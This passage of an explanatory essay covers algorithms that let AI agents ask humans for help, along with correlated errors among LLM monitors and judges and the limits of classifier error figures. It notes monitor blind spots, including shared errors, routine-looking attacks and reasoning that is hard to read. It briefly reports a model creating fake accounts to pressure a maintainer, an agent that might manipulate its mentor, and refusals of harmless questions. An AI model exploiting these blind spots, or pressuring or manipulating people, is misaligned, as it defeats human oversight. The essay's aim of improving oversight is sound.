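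Here, the agent can never act on a large Hedge weight alone. If the proposed action is unfamiliar, the agent still asks first, even when one policy holds nearly all the weight.

The guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features, $n$, that describe an input grows. The total risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of rounds with a question like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. With ten features and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 72% of rounds and the limit on the added risk is still 52%. Reducing the questions to 10% of rounds would take $10^{42}$ rounds. A useful description of a coding agent's command probably needs far more than ten features, so an overseer could use the theorem's design but could not rely on its guarantee.

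### Avoiding disaster while doing the job

The same paper left open whether an agent can also earn high rewards when some of its actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can. The paper starts from a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and an agent without help can only guess which is which.

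An agent in Hell would satisfy many older guarantees, because they depend only on how it acts in the situations it reaches, and in Hell every action is equally good. The follow-up instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

The agent can now lose the reward of all $T$ rounds through one wrong turn. If the total chance of a wrong turn is $R$, the agent's expected loss may be about $T \times R$, so its average loss per round approaches zero only if $R$ does. An algorithm that keeps the total risk of catastrophe close to zero therefore needs no changes to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

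The follow-up also lets any learner that does well when mistakes are harmless replace Hedge. For single-number inputs and a million rounds, its settings reduce the number of questions from about 100,000 to 32,000 but raise the added risk from about 1% to 3%, again ignoring constants. When there are many features, the number of questions still grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

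### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Bayesian versions of the idea keep a list of hypotheses instead of measuring distances. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with *traps*, situations in which an agent loses something it can never recover. Learners that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Kosoy's agent can instead delegate an action to a mentor (Kosoy's word is "advisor").

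The mentor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and always has at least some small chance of taking the best long-term action. Any action the mentor might take is therefore safe. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If any hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates to the mentor.

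This agent can end up much better than its mentor, because it needs the mentor only to show which actions are safe. The number of delegations grows very slowly, like the fourth root of the planning horizon. But the regret bound worsens quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the bound doesn't limit regret until the horizon reaches at least about 28 million rounds, even ignoring a constant.

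In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent imitates the mentor. It keeps the hypotheses about the mentor that are still credible, by the same test as the credible set for lone warnings. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis is that the mentor would allow a certain command with 95% probability and otherwise block it, and another puts the probability of allowing it at 60%. The agent allows the command with 60% probability, blocks it with 5% and asks with 35%.

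If the mentor would never take some action, the true hypothesis gives that action a probability of zero. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the lowest probability for that action is therefore zero, and the imitator never takes it on its own. If the threshold for dropping hypotheses is low enough, the true hypothesis stays in the set throughout with high probability.

In a toy simulation, the imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, or roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The proven limits on asking are far weaker. With ten equally likely hypotheses, two actions and a 5% chance of losing the true hypothesis, the proof allows the sum of the cubed probabilities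 of asking to reach 4 billion. Cohen and colleagues also concede that a real person's behaviour may match none of the hypotheses.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build the caution into the agent's idea of what it could lose. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could fall to $-L$ (here $L$ is the size of the worst imaginable loss). After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the reward it expects from then on falls to $-1$ or below. If $q$ is the agent's estimate of the chance that rewards will be stuck at $-L$ forever, this must happen once

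$$1-(L+1)\,q \le -1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q \ge \frac{2}{L+1}$$

With $L = 1{,}000$, the mentor takes over at the latest when $q$ reaches 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when $L$ is large enough, the agent acting alone is never the first to cause any event that a short enough program can detect. Each additional bit in the program doubles the $L$ required. Their work builds on that of Cohen and Hutter, who summarised their result as "pessimists respect precedent". The new agent is simpler, and the proofs include how fast it learns. No computer can run the agent exactly. It avoids unprecedented successes as well as disasters, and it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

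### From changing weights to asking

These methods suggest that an overseer call in a person before anything happens if the advisors disagree or the action is unfamiliar. Hedge, by contrast, changes the weights only after the outcome. The weights hardly matter to the decision to call someone, since an advisor with 1% of the weight can still prompt it.

Asking a person to examine the action also has an advantage over blocking it, because the person can determine whether the warning was right. An advisor that always warns then quickly builds a record of false alarms.

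But the person can be wrong too. Suppose again that any missed harmful action ends the run, and that half of the harmful actions the Watchful advisor misses are unfamiliar enough to trigger a question. The numbers below are averages for 10,000 actions.

| Rule | Share of harm the person recognises | Harmful actions missed | Chance of completing the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block what the Watchful advisor flags | no person involved | 2 | 14% |
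| Ask about flagged and unfamiliar actions | 100% | 1 | 37% |
| Ask about flagged and unfamiliar actions | 90% | 1.9 | 15% |
| Ask about flagged and unfamiliar actions | 13.6% | 8.8 | 0.015% |
| Block flagged actions, ask about unfamiliar ones | 90% | 1.1 | 33% |

A person who recognises 90% of harm adds almost nothing if they can also overrule the Watchful advisor, because they let through some harm it would have blocked. They help much more if they can only add blocks, although the overseer still has to deal with all 200 false alarms. The 13.6% is the share of clearly dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Those testers were answering routine permission prompts, and someone asked only about disputed cases would probably be more alert.

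Even a 37% chance of survival is far too low. For a 95% chance, the advisors and the person together could miss only about 1 harmful action in 200. Looking for disagreement among the advisors isn't enough to achieve this if they share a blind spot, as several copies of one model would. The familiarity check covers some shared blind spots, but not an attack designed to look routine.

The overseer must also set the conditions for consulting a person before it knows how good that person's answers will be. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Agents train without access to the experts, then have to decide when to call them in environments that differ from training.

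Relying on AI agents to learn by themselves when to ask seems unwise. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple strategy that usually scores perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness: gather information, then give the user clear options without acting. Some models in the training data already behaved well on both measures, but training for both at once only moved the models to a different point on the same trade-off. A fixed rule outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent learning this strategy in training.

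### Can the mentor do the job?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell promise only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance may be about the same. They suggest that it may be better to avoid uses of AI for which no nearly safe mentor exists.

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for knowledge. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier post on delegation, points out that if an action is a trap in some possible worlds and essential in others, and nothing distinguishes these worlds beforehand, nobody can guarantee a good result. When the mentor is uncertain about the world, the agent can at best learn to do what is optimal given the mentor's beliefs.

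The kind of error also matters. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates agents that learn from flawed experts. An expert whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong actions slows learning and in the worst case doesn't help, but one who mostly acts as if in a different world can leave the agent worse off than having no expert. A reviewer who consistently misunderstands the system could harm an overseer in the same way.

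In most of these models the mentor acts and doesn't have to judge the agent's proposal. Ebtekar and Cohen stress that this requires knowing one safe action, not recognising every catastrophe. Answering a permission prompt is harder, because the user has to spot what is wrong with someone else's command. An overseer may therefore get better answers by asking "what would you do here?" than by asking for approval.

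The agent may also influence the person it asks. The post on delegation allows for the agent manipulating or replacing its mentor, but its theorem requires the mentor to avoid this as if the worst possible behaviour would follow. Real people are less careful. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

A person would also need about 35 hours to review the 208 actions that the Watchful advisor flags, at ten minutes each. The agent has to wait for each answer, which is acceptable before deleting a database but not when a car is about to crash. A review after the fact, like OpenAI's within 30 minutes, comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

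In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor, and study an agent that has nobody to ask. The agent can abstain for a reward of 0, or act and receive a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how much it can lose. They assume that acting is good on the most familiar input and that the reward changes only gradually with distance from that input.

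The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of $\ln T$ for $T$ rounds, and divides it into small cells. The agent acts in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful, and it always abstains outside the region. For 10,000 rounds, the radius is about 9.2. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, the loss from a mistake is at most about nine times the largest possible gain, and the agent can learn from mistakes of that size.

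An agent that acts in the first round without checking how familiar the input is can have infinite expected regret. But Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee vanishing average regret if every input is far from anything familiar. The agent then has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. An overseer in that position with nobody to ask can only block everything, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe.

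## Do the errors of real AI advisors fit the theory?

Few overseers will have a nearly perfect mentor, so most will depend on a pool of AI advisors. Hedge's guarantees help them only if at least one advisor recognises the harm that the others overlook, past errors are a fair guide to future ones, and someone can tell when a monitor has missed something. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on all three conditions, most seriously on the hope that advisors fail on different cases.

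### Ten advisors with one blind spot

If all ten advisors call a harmful action safe, the overseer loses 1,000 whatever its weights are. Every advisor also loses 1,000, so the action adds nothing to regret and leaves the weights unchanged, which means the overseer learns nothing about whom to trust.

Suppose all ten advisors are as good as the Watchful one, and the overseer blocks an action whenever any of them objects. If their misses are independent, all ten miss only about one harmful action in 10 million. If instead 15% of harmful actions fool every advisor and only the remaining misses are independent, each advisor still misses 20%, but the pool misses 15%.

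The ten advisors can then do worse than one. If their false alarms are independent, the pool wrongly blocks about 18% of harmless actions. Its total loss is about 3,300, compared with 2,200 for a single Watchful advisor. If the misses were independent, the pool's loss would be about 1,800.

### How much do language models' errors overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

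| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Errors also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task less like an exam.

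Models from the same company tend to share more errors, but so do accurate models from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts that two models from different companies will agree 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. An overseer that picks the most accurate model from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects.

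These percentages don't apply directly to oversight. If the only verdicts are "safe" and "harmful", two advisors that are both wrong necessarily agree, so the overseer needs to know how often both are wrong about the same action.

A measure in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer to this. It builds on *error consistency*:

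$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Independent errors give $\kappa = 0$, and identical errors give $\kappa = 1$. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, it reduces to the formula above.

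For two advisors that each catch 80% of harmful actions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Solving for the share of harmful actions that both miss gives

$$0.04 + 0.16\,\kappa$$

At $\kappa = 0.25$, the two advisors miss the same 8% of harmful actions, twice as many as if their errors were independent, and at $\kappa = 0.5$ they miss the same 12%.

Goel and colleagues calculated their measure for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not make the mistakes much more varied. They studied only multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the trend.

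The models in both studies are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

Different models often failed on the same variant. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures. The researchers kept only questions that some model in a test panel got wrong, which may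 have increased the overlap, but 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions.

People might be more independent advisors. Across 19 kinds of question, people tended to be less accurate on the kinds where models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well at counting objects, which models often get wrong.

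Anthropic's study of permission prompts in Claude Code is less encouraging, because its testers helped least with the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Real monitoring may have even less variety than these leaderboards. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor from the same model family as the agent may overlook the mistakes that the agent is most likely to make.

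An overseer can't learn much from ten harmful actions about whether two advisors tend to miss the same ones. If each advisor misses 2 of the 10 and their errors are independent, they will still share at least one miss 38% of the time. A set of 100 planted cases works better. Two advisors that each miss 20 of them would share about 4 misses if their errors are independent and about 8 if $\kappa = 0.25$.

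### When another model keeps the score

Shared errors also distort the record if an AI judge decides which actions were harmful. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

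Accuracy explains part of the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and how favorably the judge rates it, because good judges resemble other good models. But the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice questions (41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

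Kim and colleagues explain how this happens. A judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and it can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. They recommend calibrating each judge-model pair against known answers.

The effect on Hedge can be large. Suppose advisors A and B each raise 200 false alarms and miss 2 of the 10 harmful actions, but they miss different ones. The judge misses the same 2 as A.

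| | True loss | Loss according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,200 | 200 |
| B | 2,200 | 2,202 |

The judge marks A's two misses as correct passes and counts B's catches of the same two actions as two more false alarms. It also correctly marks both of B's own misses as errors. As a result, at the small-loss learning rate of 0.00145, the overseer cuts B's weight to about 5.5% of A's, although the two advisors are equally good.

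### How far does a record carry over?

The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, they passed an average of 86% of the question families. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four runs each.

Some of the drop occurs because one error in 16 answers fails a family. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would pass. The models do better than that because a model tends to get a particular question right every time or wrong every time.

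Repeating a test therefore adds little evidence. By the rule of three, 300 clean verdicts support a miss rate below 1%. But if they came from running 50 planted cases six times each, they may provide little more evidence than 50 verdicts, which support only a rate below 6%. Asking the same advisor again also corrects few of its errors. The top five models were right on 96.9% of questions with one try and right at least once on 97.8% with four tries, which recovers about three in ten of the errors.

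Testing a model on close variants of a question can miss its errors. For the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one variant that the model ever got wrong, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six runs. An overseer could therefore see 18 correct answers in such a family without any warning that the model can fail on the fourth variant.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading a changed detail. This kind of error seems especially relevant to monitors, because a monitor that makes it might approve a command that empties the live database if it looks like the usual command for emptying a test database.

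The same name can also stand for very different advisors, depending on the version, the settings and the task:

| Change | Families passed before | Families passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum to low reasoning effort | 68% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 50% | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, mathematical to visual questions | 93% | 48% |

An overseer that lowers an advisor's reasoning effort to save money should probably treat the changed advisor as a new one. The overseer also has to decide how to interpret refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, although the questions were harmless. Counting such refusals as warnings would nearly double the Watchful advisor's false alarms.

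Error rates on the benchmark are higher than in everyday use, because the researchers looked for questions that models fail. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models recognise danger. However, ranking the 18 models by accuracy on a single try gives almost the same order as the strict measure, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Hedge only needs the advisors' correct order, so a record with inaccurate error rates can still be useful if it ranks them correctly.

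### What do published error rates establish?

Anthropic's figures for the Claude Code classifier show how much harder misses are to measure than false alarms, because the company had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on but 10,000 tool calls. Standard 95% ranges for the two rates lead to very different uncertainties in the running example:

| Error | Published rate | 95% range | Loss over 10,000 actions |
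|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 17% | 9% to 30% | 900 to 3,000 |
| False alarms | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% | 29 to 54 |

The overseer knows the loss from false alarms to within about 25, but the loss from misses only to within about 2,100. In the study with testers, the classifier missed only 11% of the planted commands. Planted commands may have been easier to catch than real ones, but there were so few real cases that the difference in miss rates could also be due to chance.

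Anthropic runs monitors in production that inspect a model's internal activity instead of its outputs, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has reason to keep working on them because monitors that only read outputs and written reasoning may get worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

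AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and that the limits of many are poorly understood. A monitor's miss rate depends on the system it watches as well as on the monitor. So if a developer updates its coding agent, the overseer can't simply carry over a monitor's old record, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Measuring rare errors also requires extremely accurate labels. Kelly and colleagues used one model to grade the answers and another to check those the first had marked wrong. The second model flagged 3% of these as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers. That rate of possible mislabeling is good for a benchmark but would be far too high in the running example.

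If a grader wrongly labels 0.3% of harmless actions as harmful, the record contains 30 harmless actions labelled harmful alongside the 10 that really are. The Watchful advisor passes nearly all of those 30, so its recorded loss rises from 2,200 to about 31,600. An advisor that always warns has a recorded loss of only 9,960 and looks far better. A person could fix this by checking the 40 actions labelled harmful. Finding harmful actions that the grader labelled harmless is much harder, because they are mixed in with nearly 10,000 others.

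Outside evaluators may provide better figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene in their actions. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems so they can verify safety practices and monitor such measures.

### Experiments with learned weights

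A direct test of the theory would give an overseer several AI monitors and let it adjust their weights as it discovered their errors. The test would need to include some rare, very damaging actions. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

*SkillAggregation* (2024) studies how to combine yes-or-no verdicts from several language-model judges, including by weighting each judge by its estimated skill. It works on a fixed dataset without true labels, so it doesn't learn from errors as they happen. Without labels, a method has to infer a judge's skill from how its verdicts compare with the other judges' verdicts. In a pool with nine near-silent monitors, the Watchful advisor's eight catches would look much like its 200 false alarms.

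*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) adjusts weights over time, but for people who compare language-model answers, not for AI advisors. After each comparison, a person's weight falls further the more their feedback differed from the preference that turned out to be correct. The rule is meant to make honest feedback the best way to gain long-term influence, much as Freeman and colleagues' rule does for forecasters. The paper provides a regret guarantee and simulations, but learning which of two answers is better has no equivalent of a long quiet period before a catastrophe.

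*Not-a-Bandit* ran Hedge on real language models to speed up text generation, so a bad choice only wasted some computing time. Liu and Etesami's online committee of language models is closer to a pool of advisors, but its models answer questions rather than monitor for danger.

None of these experiments tests what happens to a good monitor's weight when its misses are rare and very harmful. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, such a test would need about 100,000 actions to include 100 harmful ones. Planting harmful actions would be faster, but planting enough to save much time would also remove the long gaps between them that cause the problem.
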